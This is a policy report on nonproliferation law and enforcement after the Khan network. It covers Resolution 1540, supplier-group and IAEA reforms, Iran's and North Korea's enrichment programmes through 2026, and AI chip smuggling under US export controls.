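The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* sets out states' main duties in its first three paragraphs. Paragraph 1 forbids states from supporting non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from engaging in any of these activities, attempting them, taking part as accomplices,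 or assisting or financing them.

Paragraph 3 deals with "related materials", which are materials, equipment and technology that could help someone design, make or use such weapons. This paragraph matters most for a network like Khan's, which sold centrifuge parts rather than finished bombs. It requires states to account for these items, protect them, and police their borders against smuggling and illicit brokering. States must also control exports, transit, transshipment and re-export, along with the related financing and transport. They must check end users and punish violations.

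The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures once it has found a threat to international peace. The resolution therefore opens by declaring the spread of these weapons such a threat. Paragraphs 1 to 3 all begin with "Decides", the word the Council uses for binding orders. The resolution binds all UN members without needing their signature, including Pakistan, which had avoided the duties of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by not signing it.

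Other parts of the resolution use the weaker phrase "calls upon", including the request for a first report within six months and the advice to draw up national control lists.

The weak wording on lists matters because the duties in paragraph 3 depend on those lists. An item counts as related material only if "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" cover it or a national list includes it. The natural reading is that these include the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so countries outside the group now had to control at least the goods on its lists. But many of the goods Khan's suppliers bought were on no list, and the resolution does not require a catch-all control. Even under a law that met the resolution's terms, the Malaysian factory SCOPE could have bought its uncontrolled aluminium from Singapore without a licence.

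### Who counts as a non-state actor

A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A person's status therefore depends on who authorised the act, regardless of who employs them. A government scientist who secretly sells designs is a non-state actor, while a private company that builds missiles under a government contract is not.

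Nikitin (2016), a Russian security specialist writing in the journal *1540 Compass*, reads the resolution more broadly, as obliging states to keep private military companies away from any activity related to these weapons. The definition offers little support for this reading, because a company that guards a weapons site under contract acts under the state's authority.

Khan's customers were all governments. Under the definition, paragraph 2 would not have applied to Matuq, because he ran Libya's nuclear programme on behalf of the Libyan state. Whether it covers the suppliers is less certain. Read broadly, the paragraph requires states to punish any private person who helps to develop a nuclear weapon, including someone like Tahir who helps a foreign government, but it can also be read to cover only those who help other non-state actors.

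Paragraph 3 avoids this problem because it does not mention non-state actors. Its controls apply to sensitive exports whether the sender or the buyer is a company, a smuggler or a state.

### How such laws would have applied to the Khan network

Paragraph 3 would have required Malaysia to have an export law that covered listed centrifuge parts. SCOPE would probably have needed a licence to ship its casings to Dubai, and Tahir could have faced charges for brokering the order. SCOPE's staff would have been harder to convict, because they could have said they believed Tahir's cover story. Officials would still have had to recognise the parts.

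The resolution would have made the largest difference in Dubai. Paragraph 3 covers almost everything the network did there, from re-exporting goods to misstating the end user. Even with the resolution in force, customs officers would still have depended on tips. In March 2014, the United Arab Emirates sent the UN an account of its own effective practices.

In Pakistan, the answer depends on what Khan's superiors had approved. If he acted alone, he was a non-state actor despite his government post, and Pakistan would have had to prosecute him for exporting centrifuges without permission. If a general approved a sale in return for a bribe, as the disputed letter of 1998 alleges, Khan would probably still have been a non-state actor, because a corrupt approval gives no lawful authority. But Pakistani prosecutors and courts would have decided this, and the government could have pardoned him afterwards,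 as Musharraf did in February 2004. The resolution requires states to enforce their laws but does not mention pardons.

If Pakistan's government formally approved the sales to North Korea, paragraph 2 would not have covered Khan's part in them. Paragraph 1 would not have applied either, because it concerns support for non-state actors and North Korea is a state. Pakistan would still have been in breach of paragraph 3, since a government that sells centrifuges to a country seeking a bomb is not maintaining controls "to prevent the proliferation" of nuclear weapons. But the officials responsible for the breach would also have controlled the licences and the police, so only the Security Council could have acted against them.

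In *Act Now to Deter the Next Nuclear Smuggling State*, Spector wanted the Council to use Resolution 1540 against governments that buy through smugglers. He reasoned that since every state must have export controls, a government that deliberately evades other countries' controls undermines the Council's authority. In an essay for *1540 Compass*, he noted that no treaty forbids this conduct and that the sanctions on Iran and North Korea had never penalised them specifically for it. His proposal would have covered the part of the Khan case that paragraph 2 misses, but he expected the Council to leave it out of its 2016 review of the resolution.

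### The objection that the Council was legislating

Most of the Council's binding decisions concern a particular country or conflict, but Resolution 1540 set general rules for all states, with no end date. At least 48 governments spoke in an open debate on 22 April 2004, and several questioned whether the Council had the right to set such rules. India, which was not a member of the Council, had "basic concerns" about the Council's tendency to assume "new and wider powers of legislation". The Stimson Center also quotes India as asking, "who will monitor the monitors?"

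The objection has force because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, but here 15 governments made rules for more than 190. The five permanent members, who drafted the text among themselves, all had nuclear weapons and could veto any later change. SIPRI's *Appendix 11A* also raises the question of whether the Council was exceeding its authority. In a second debate in 2007, Indonesia repeated the complaint about the Council's legislative role, and Cuba criticised the resolution's "deliberately ambiguous provisions". Both countries, along with Iran and South Africa, feared that such measures diverted attention from disarmament, according to Reaching Critical Will.

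One answer is that the Council had done this before. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* compares the resolution with Resolution 1373, which in 2001 required all countries to adopt counter-terrorism laws. But a single precedent, then less than three years old, does not prove that the Council had the power in either case.

The practical case for Resolution 1540 is stronger than the legal one. The existing treaties had different members and different rules, and a new treaty would have taken years and bound only the governments that joined it. Smugglers can choose where to work, and Khan's partners used Malaysia and Dubai, where the law did not stop them. A rule for all states was therefore useful, but that does not show that the Charter allowed the Council to make it.

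The drafters also made concessions. States adopt the required laws "in accordance with their national procedures" and do not have to accept inspectors. The resolution may not alter their rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the work of the IAEA.

Opposition has since faded. Bunn, also in *1540 Compass*, wrote in 2016 that the resolution had become broadly accepted. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that in February 2026 India itself taught a course on the resolution and trade controls to more than 20 officials from nine countries. The legal question remains unsettled, but few governments now cite it as a reason to ignore the resolution.

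### Laws on paper

By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had filed a first report on how they were carrying out the resolution, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. This count is high, but it is a poor measure of the laws themselves. Ten years earlier, 176 states had filed a first report, and 63 of them had never sent a second. Governments had submitted more than three-quarters of all reports by the end of 2008.

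The UN Security Council's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) draws on a standard table, called a matrix, that experts working for the Council's committee on the resolution had filled in for each state. The matrix listed 332 measures that a state might have taken under paragraphs 2 and 3. In 2016 the average state had taken 159 of them, or 48 percent, up from 134 in 2011.

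The gaps were wide in border and export controls, which matter most against smuggling networks. Western states had 90 percent of the possible measures, the Asia-Pacific region 36 percent and Africa 18 percent. The table compares some of the controls relevant to Khan's trade. Where the review counts nuclear, chemical and biological items separately, the table gives the nuclear figures.

| Type of control | States with it in 2011 | States with it in 2016 | Where it would have mattered |
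|---|---|---|---|
| Export control law | 116 | 137 | SCOPE's shipments to Dubai |
| Export licensing | 90 | 114 | The same shipments |
| End-user controls | 71 | 77 | False statements about the buyer |
| Controls on brokering | 74 | 65 | Tahir's orders from workshops in other countries |
| Catch-all control | 59 | 60 | Ordinary metal and machine tools |
| Technology on control lists | 69 | 73 | Centrifuge drawings |
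| Controls on financing illicit trade | 33 | 109 | Payments to suppliers |

Controls on financing show by far the largest rise, but the figure probably overstates what states could do against a network like Khan's. According to the review, these controls come mainly from laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. Counter-terrorism laws generally require proof of terrorist intent, while Resolution 1540 does not. Khan's suppliers wanted money and their customers were governments, so a prosecutor with only a counter-terrorism law might have had no case against them.

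The nine-state fall in brokering controls may reflect a stricter reading of existing laws rather than repeals. The review gives this explanation for a similar drop in biological controls. In 2016, only about a third of states had a law aimed at the kind of work Tahir did, and even fewer, at most 41, controlled the transport services that carry such goods.

Some carriers run their own checks. UNODA describes how the delivery company DHL screens shipments, customers and vendors against sanctions lists. Such screening works best against names that governments already know, but Khan's partners could set up a new trading company whenever they needed one.

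The review also found that 146 states prohibited private groups from making nuclear weapons in 2016, but only 117 had measures to enforce the ban. For acquiring nuclear weapons, the figures were 142 and 109. The matrices seem to count mainly legal penalties as enforcement, and they do not show how often officials inspect cargo, refuse a licence or bring a case. South Africa's permit law, for example, carried penalties but did not stop Tradefin's work for Libya.

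The experts had to rely on what governments reported or published. According to the review, the matrices also do not reflect a country's industry or its place in world trade. A small state with no nuclear industry can score badly without posing much risk, while one gap in the laws of a busy port can matter a great deal.

Bunn thought the yes-or-no questions in the matrices were too crude, and that nobody had defined what made a control system "appropriate" and "effective". He wanted more on-site assessments, such as the review Croatia and Poland did of each other's systems. In the same issue of the journal, the Indian researcher Rajiv Nayan worried that the matrices had led some countries to copy practices they did not need. He also complained that many officials moved to jobs where they could not use their training. These criticisms suggest that a rising score is weak evidence of better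 enforcement.

The next comprehensive review ended in 2022. On 30 November of that year, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2663, which extended the committee's mandate to November 2032. It kept the committee's experts and ordered another review before December 2027, according to United Nations (2022). It did not add to the duties in the first three paragraphs of Resolution 1540.

In March 2026, 22 years after the Council made national export control laws compulsory, a UN-attended forum in Manila heard that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had such laws. That left five without them in the region where SCOPE made its parts. Officials at another meeting in Manila that month stressed that a system could no longer be judged by its lists and licensing procedures alone, and that how well officials and companies applied them mattered equally.

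### A committee without inspectors

The 1540 Committee, which oversees the resolution, consists of the 15 members of the Security Council and has a group of up to nine experts. Its estimated budget in 2016 was $3.1 million, as Scott Spence of the legal organisation VERTIC reported in *1540 Compass*.

The experts cannot inspect anything. They generally cannot approach a government unless it invites them, and the Stimson Center notes that they may not tell a state directly how to carry out the resolution. If a state passes a law and never applies it, the committee may not find out. The committee also cannot impose sanctions or any other penalty. In the resolution, the Council promised only to "take further decisions which may be required", and any permanent member could veto such a decision.

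The committee therefore relies on persuasion and help. Another Stimson Center paper calls the resolution a "sweeping, unfunded" mandate, and poorer countries have often asked for assistance. The committee puts them in touch with governments and organisations that offer it, but this has worked badly. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) counted 14 requests and 45 offers in about five years, very few of which had led to assistance. Visits seem to have done more good. Spence found that 14 visits since 2012 had apparently led to four requests for help and three national plans. The sample is small, and governments that invite the committee may already be the most willing to act.

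In the 2016 review, Spain, Britain and the United States wanted a stronger system, while Russia and China saw no need for radical change. Members disagreed over whether experts could propose a visit without waiting for an invitation. Some also feared "naming and shaming", or too heavy a burden on small countries that posed no risk. The final report was a compromise with fairly general recommendations, according to Security Council Report's *Open Debate and Adoption of Resolution on the 1540 Comprehensive Review* (2016). When the Council adopted a follow-up resolution that December, Britain regretted that it gave the committee so few new tools, and China warned against infringing national sovereignty, according to United Nations coverage of the meeting.

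The committee has also been slow to give practical advice. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider preparing a technical guide for states. The first guide, on national export controls, appeared only after Panama took over the chair. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a British statement to the Council in March 2026, MacNaughtan credits the guide to Panama's leadership in 2025. A guide could save a small ministry a lot of work, but governments don't have to use it.

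### Disputes in 2025 and preparations for 2027

The committee normally makes decisions only when no member objects, so one government can hold up its work. In August 2025 it still had not agreed on a work programme for the year that began in February. According to the UN's *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the United States blamed China for the delay and accused it of spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade. China rejected this and argued that developing countries had a right to peaceful technology and that governments should lift restrictions on it. Pakistan's representative warned that the supplier groups "must avoid cartelization", a complaint that developing countries outside those groups have often made.

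The United States also accused Russia of preventing the experts from attending training courses and conferences, especially those with Western sponsors. Russia replied that the committee must keep strictly to its mandate and could not take on "control and oversight". Outreach is one of the few tools the experts have, and when they miss a regional meeting, officials there lose a chance to ask how to write or apply a law.

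Members agreed on a programme for the year beginning in February 2026, but MacNaughtan said in March that "unwarranted objections" were still keeping experts away from events. The Council had not yet chosen a new chair for the committee, so the United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, gave the annual briefing in the chair's place.

The committee adopted a plan for the 2027 review in December 2025 and asked governments to send updated information for their matrices by the end of May 2026. South Korea has questioned whether the template for the matrices, last revised in 2017, still suits current technology. In March 2026, three of the nine posts in the group of experts that helps with this work were vacant.

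## 2004–2026: New supplier rules and inspections, and whether denying supply works

Resolution 1540 made export controls compulsory but left most of their content to each government. After 2003 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the IAEA and Pakistan also changed their own rules and methods, with less attention. Iran and North Korea, two of the network's customers, have since built many centrifuges, and scholars disagree about how much difference it makes to deny such states foreign technology.

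### Licences for unlisted goods

The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Göteborg, Sweden, in May 2004, three months after Khan's confession. USINFO (2004), a US government information service, reported that members discussed his procurement network and agreed to add a catch-all control to their dual-use guidelines. Under this control, members should require a licence even for an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended for a "nuclear explosive activity" (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *Are there provisions to control items that are not listed*). The group encourages members to tell each other when they refuse a licence.

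A catch-all control depends on what the exporter or the government knows about the buyer. Such a rule would have required Van Doorne's Transmissie, the Dutch exporter of steel tubes, to get a licence, because its managers believed the tubes were for centrifuges. Dutch officials could also have used it to block the unlisted goods that Henk Slebos was sending to Pakistan.

The rule is less effective when a seller believes a buyer's cover story. It is also worded more narrowly than the 1992 dual-use rule, which covers goods for any nuclear plant outside safeguards as well as goods for explosives. Some members of the group, including the United States and Germany, had adopted catch-all powers in the early 1990s, so the decision mainly affected those that had not. Membership had never guaranteed good enforcement, and SIPRI pointed out that several of Khan's collaborators operated from member countries.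 Catch-all powers were still uncommon outside the group in 2016.

### How the IAEA follows purchases

The investigation of the Khan network led the IAEA to set up a small unit to analyse nuclear trade. The agency also began asking governments to put it in touch with manufacturers, who could volunteer details of suspicious enquiries. A refused enquiry leaves no customs record, but the company's sales staff know who asked, what they wanted and how many. Several enquiries from different countries can reveal a programme that no single company or licensing officer would recognise. But this works only if both the government and the company agree to help.

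The IAEA now compares what states declare with trade information, among other sources, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Its analysts work out each route by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, including through a secret plant, and estimate how long each would take. With outside experts' help, they have defined a model secret plant and the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build it. The agency devotes more inspections and analysis to routes that would take two years or less or that involve the most sensitive material.

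This is a large change from the 1970s, when inspectors counted uranium and had little reason to ask about machine tools. But by mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of the method to only 45 states, all of which had accepted the Additional Protocol and satisfied the agency that they had no undeclared material. The agency started with these countries, the least likely to be hiding something, partly because it had the most information about them. It planned to adapt the method for other states later.

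### Who has accepted the Additional Protocol

The IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025 and 47 with a safeguards agreement but no Protocol in force. According to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, which would raise the total to about 146.

After a state accepts the Protocol, the IAEA evaluates it as a whole. Only then can the agency draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to the European Union statement, 75 states have this conclusion and 63 are still under evaluation.

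Membership of the Additional Protocol has improved most in places where the network traded. The United Arab Emirates brought a Protocol into force in 2010 and must now report exports of trigger-list equipment, including licensed exports through companies in Dubai. But Pakistan, North Korea and Iran do not apply one, so the total of 146 members overstates how much the Protocol would help against the sellers and buyers in Khan's trade.

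### Pakistan's export law

Pakistan's parliament passed an export control act in September 2004. It covers goods, technology and know-how related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and it includes a catch-all control. The maximum penalty is 14 years in prison. The act applies to people in government service and to Pakistanis working abroad, so it would have covered Khan and his travelling associates. The government issued control lists in 2005 and set up a licensing office in the foreign ministry in 2007.

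The act closed the most obvious legal gap by covering agencies under the Ministry of Defence, which the 2000 procedures had exempted. A change in supervision probably mattered more. In the early 2000s, a military body called the Strategic Plans Division took over the laboratories' security and finances, so Khan's successors lack his freedom to run their own guards and accounts. Outsiders cannot check how well this works, because IAEA inspectors still have no access to Pakistan's weapons laboratories.

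### Proposals that governments turned down

In February 2004 the IAEA's head, ElBaradei, wrote in the New York Times that export controls rested on a gentlemen's agreement that left out many countries with growing industries. He called for "binding, treaty-based controls" on all states. Resolution 1540 adopted part of this idea two months later, but governments never negotiated the treaty. Unlike the resolution, a treaty could have set common licensing standards and given an international body the power to check them. The established suppliers would also have had to share control over the rules with countries that had long complained about them, and those countries would have had to accept restrictions they had never agreed to.

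President Bush made two proposals to the Nuclear Suppliers Group that year. The first would have made the Additional Protocol a condition for nuclear imports. The Arms Control Association reported that Argentina and Brazil, which had not adopted the Protocol, expressed reservations, while Russia wanted to apply the condition only to enrichment and reprocessing. The second proposal, which met more resistance, would have barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without working plants. In 2011 the group adopted narrower criteria for those two technologies. These call for the Protocol or an alternative that suits the regional inspection system of Argentina and Brazil.

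Governments also did not agree to routinely share the export licences they granted. Sharing refusals does not help against a network that gets licences with believable paperwork. If several countries had compared the licences they granted, they might have noticed that one trading company was buying tubes, motors and pumps from different places. Companies worry that sharing this data would expose their customers and prices to competitors. It would also tell some governments more than others want them to know.

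One partial exception came after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, when the Security Council had to approve sales of listed nuclear and dual-use goods to Iran in advance. A working group reviewed each application, so several governments could see the same purchases before delivery. Exporters submitted only a few dozen proposals in the first years, and smugglers bypassed the process. The arrangement ended when the Council's earlier sanctions returned in 2025.

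### The dispute over supply-side controls

In *Proliferation Rings*, Chaim Braun and Christopher Chyba (2004) argued that the Khan network was part of a wider change in which developing states with different skills traded with each other, so one could supply missiles and another centrifuges. Their evidence included North Korea's missile sales to Pakistan and Iran and Khan's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They feared that these states would eventually need little from the industrial countries, whose export controls would then lose most of their effect. They wanted both tighter controls and measures to reduce states' desire for weapons.

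Alexander Montgomery (2005) replied in *Ringing in Proliferation* that the centrifuge trade looked more like a wheel than a ring, with Khan's operation at the hub and customers who dealt mainly with it rather than with each other. Removing the hub would therefore do far more damage than arresting suppliers at the edge. He also stressed tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. A buyer could own drawings and parts and still fail to make them work, as Iran and Libya had found. On this view, governments had time to bargain and did not need to treat the spread of weapons as inevitable.

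In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans argued that the main obstacle to a bomb is usually management within the state seeking it. Scientists need professional independence to plan and to correct mistakes, but rulers of states with weak institutions tend to interfere, reward loyalty and demand quick results. In *Botching the Bomb*, an article from the same year, he counted seven countries that had started dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Export controls also became stricter after 1970, so the dates alone cannot show whether management or export controls explain the difference. His case studies, including Iraq's, are better evidence for his argument.

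Scott Kemp was more pessimistic in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and found that most successful programmes had worked largely without foreign help, often with small teams and ordinary workshop equipment. The basic centrifuge design dates from the 1950s, and general industry has improved greatly since. He concluded that many states could build enough centrifuges for a weapon if they chose to, and that they refrain more for political reasons than for lack of access.

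Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Kemp examines what a competent team can do, while Hymans examines why so many governments fail to assemble one and let it work. A more serious problem for Kemp is that many of his 20 countries, such as Britain, Japan and Australia, had advanced industries and good universities, so their success is weak evidence that Libya could have done the same. Building a working centrifuge in a laboratory is also much easier than building a plant with thousands of them.

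### Iran from 2006 to the strikes of 2025

In 2006, Iran first enriched uranium in a cascade at Natanz, 19 years after its first purchase from the network. By 2015 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, most based on the P-1. Under an agreement with six governments that July, it cut the number enriching uranium to about 5,000. Inspectors also gained regular access to the workshops that made important centrifuge parts. Ordinary safeguards had never covered these workshops.

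After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran stepped up its programme. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent that April. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) states that inspectors have also had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has or whether it is making more.

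Iran also stopped applying the rule that states must report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. The IAEA says Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities under comprehensive safeguards that does not apply it. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States attacked three sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

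At the start of the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, so this stock would be enough for about ten if enriched further. Most of the work of enriching it to 90 percent was already done. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 993 are uranium-238. Enriching to 60 percent removes about 988 of these, and going from 60 to 90 percent removes only about four more.

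### Restored sanctions and renewed fighting

Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In September it agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return, but France, Germany and Britain had already asked to restore the old UN sanctions because Iran had breached the 2015 agreement. Six Security Council resolutions took effect again on 28 September, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) reports. They prohibit Iran from enriching any uranium. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked Iran for a full account of its uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

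Satellite pictures showed the IAEA regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. On 6 February 2026 the agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran answered that the site had been attacked illegally. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped all its inspections there. Satellite pictures showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz. Inspectors returned at the start of June, but only to the power station at Bushehr. That month the agency told its board that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, meaning it could no longer match its earlier measurements to whatever was there (IAEA 2026).

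In a September statement, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western governments that deal with Iran's case proposed a resolution to report Iran's breach to the Security Council. They noted that the IAEA's board had put off doing so at five meetings. The IAEA had had no access to any declared site since the Bushehr visit, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

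Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that by November inspectors had returned to Bushehr but to no other site. The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating in June 2025. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the fourth plant was or whether it held any uranium. The bombing removed much of Iran's known capacity but left outsiders with less information about the rest.

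### North Korea's enrichment sites

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and follows the country's programme through satellite images and published material, including photographs in state media. The plant that American visitors saw in 2010 is at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. A second plant is at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

Both sites grew in 2026. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reported in September that a new building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades and that an expanded annex at Kangson had begun operating. North Korean officials had told the visitors in 2010 that their first plant held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. If the new cascades are the same size, the building has room for more than 9,000 centrifuges, nearly as many as Libya ordered.

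North Korea then began work on the original Yongbyon plant, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that builders started the extension in mid-September and had finished the outside by late October. The construction visible by satellite shows that North Korea is confident enough in its centrifuges to keep building room for them, though satellites cannot show how many are inside or how well they run.

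### What the buyers' records support

The table shows these programmes alongside the two others that depended on Khan. It lists Pakistan as a buyer because Khan began by buying for it.

| Buyer | First known purchases | First success | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | Enriched uranium in April 1978 | Enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s |
| Iran | 1987 | Tested a P-1 at the end of the 1990s | About 19,000 centrifuges by 2015; 60 percent enrichment in 2021 |
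| Libya | About 1990 | Tested a P-1 in October 2000 | No working cascade when it gave up in 2003 |
| North Korea | Uncertain, probably by the late 1990s | Not known | Working plant by 2010; still expanding in 2026 |

Pakistan was by far the fastest, and it was the only buyer that hired the engineer as well as getting the drawings. This fits Montgomery's point about tacit knowledge. Khan had spent more than three years around European centrifuge experts, while Iran's researchers had to ask middlemen in Dubai. Pakistan also started before governments controlled exports of inverters and machine tools, so its speed cannot be due to Khan's experience alone.

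So far, Montgomery has also been right about the hub. Nobody has publicly identified another private seller of complete enrichment plants since 2004. But removing a hub prevents future sales and does little about customers who have already learned from it. The network was broken up too late to stop Iran or North Korea, which already had what they needed to build their own centrifuges.

One strong later case supports Braun and Chyba's prediction. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that, according to American intelligence, was a reactor built with North Korean help. The IAEA judged in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. This was trade between two developing states in a plant that could make plutonium. But buyers still depend on the industrial economies. Iran and North Korea have kept buying materials and instruments made in the United States, Europe, Japan and China, and export controls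 still apply to those purchases.

Of the four countries, Libya fits Hymans's argument best and North Korea is the hardest for him to explain. North Korea's rulers are as personal and intrusive as any he describes, yet their engineers have built several plants under heavy sanctions. The rulers may have protected the weapons programme from the way they run the rest of the country. Iran falls in between. Its programme was slow and badly staffed at first, but it progressed steadily once the state put more people and money into it.

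None of the four states directly tests Kemp's main claim, because all of them had foreign help. Libya tried to develop a centrifuge with a European expert in the 1980s and failed, which suggests that Kemp's findings do not apply to every state. But his argument describes Iran and North Korea well today. Each can make its own centrifuges, so continuing to deny them complete machines would achieve almost nothing.

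### Smuggling since Khan

Later smuggling cases mostly involve one kind of item at a time. In January 2016 an American court sentenced Sihai Cheng, a Chinese citizen, to nine years in prison for his part in sending Iran, through China, American sensors that enrichment plants use to measure gas pressure. According to the US Justice Department, Cheng and his partners supplied more than 1,000 of them between 2009 and 2012. His partners got export licences by naming false customers, much as Khan's suppliers had done. Unlike Khan's network, Cheng did not offer Iran centrifuges, drawings or training.

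In a second case, the Justice Department announced charges in January 2020 against five men linked to Business World, a company in Rawalpindi, Pakistan. The indictment lists 38 exports from 29 American companies between 2014 and 2019, for Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and another weapons-related organisation. It does not accuse the American companies of knowing who the real customers were. No court had tested these allegations when prosecutors published them. The alleged scheme closely resembles Khan's original buying operation, in which front companies collected many separate goods for one state, rather than his later sales to other countries.

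The third case shows how such goods can travel with ordinary trade. In 2016 the research groups C4ADS and the Asan Institute reported that companies connected to Dandong Hongxiang, a Chinese company that traded with North Korea on a large scale, had shipped aluminium oxide and other dual-use materials there. That September, American prosecutors charged the company and four people over payments for a sanctioned North Korean bank, not over the materials.

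These buyers already had engineers who knew what to order, so they did not need a seller like Khan. He was most useful to a state such as Libya that could not design a plant itself. Known cases are a biased sample, because a single shipment of American goods is easier to detect and prosecute than a quiet transfer of designs. Still, an order as large as Libya's would involve dozens of workshops and a lot of money, and would be hard to hide for long from agencies that now look for such orders.

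### Delay, cost and warning

Controls clearly made a programme more expensive, but the added cost probably stopped nobody, because it is small for a government that has decided it needs a bomb. Pakistan paid well above the market price and kept buying.

Denying supply does cause delay, but the delay is hard to measure. Williamson estimated it at about two years for Pakistan. Iran took 19 years to get from its first purchase to its first enrichment, and export controls explain some of that time but not most of it. They contributed by forcing Iran to buy from the network instead of from a proper vendor. Much of the time was lost to poor parts, a tiny staff and a suspension of enrichment during talks with European governments.

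The benefit of denying supply with the best evidence is that it gives governments warning. They learned of Pakistan's inverters, North Korea's search for materials in 2001 and Libya's plant because the buyers had to approach many companies and middlemen. If these states could have ordered a finished plant openly, they would have left a clearer trail but also had their plants much sooner. Warning helps only when governments act on it, as the United States did with Libya in 2003 but largely failed to do with Pakistan in the 1980s.

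These benefits shrink as a buyer learns. Iran would still need some foreign materials to rebuild thousands of centrifuges, and controls could slow that down. But it would need far fewer machines to finish enriching the 440 kilograms of uranium already at 60 percent, and it may have them in storage. Export controls could not stop Iran from using stored machines, and inspectors would need access to Isfahan to know whether the work had begun.

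## 2022–2026: Smuggling of AI chips under export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. An AI chip is a processor that does many calculations at once, and developers connect thousands of them in data centres to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer. Like the export rules of Khan's time, these controls depend on sellers knowing where their goods will end up, and smugglers have again used companies in third countries to hide the destination.

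The official reasons for the controls are mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, lists the uses that worry the government in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), including developing weapons of mass destruction, breaking into computer networks and spreading disinformation.

### What the rules restrict

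The main rule requires exporters to have a licence to send chips such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, or servers (data-centre computers) that contain them, to mainland China or Hong Kong. In late 2023 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they take delivery. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling legally to Chinese customers.

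In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Companies were then unsure how much of the earlier guidance still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

For much of this period, a seller could ship chips to a company in Singapore without a licence if the company did not appear to be Chinese. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which sell to distributors and cloud companies (firms that rent out computing power), and any of these buyers can resell the chips. Each seller checks its own customer. Often only the last step breaks the law, and it takes place outside the United States.

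### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

The researchers had no customs data on illegal shipments, so they modeled two likely routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities directly from server makers and re-export some of them. The number of front companies and the size of their orders are uncertain, so the researchers gave each a range. They then repeatedly picked random values from these ranges and calculated the total number of chips smuggled. The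 median estimate was 140,000.

The ranges came mostly from press reports. Six news outlets had described large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. The researchers also found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several sellers could have advertised the same chips, and some might have had none.

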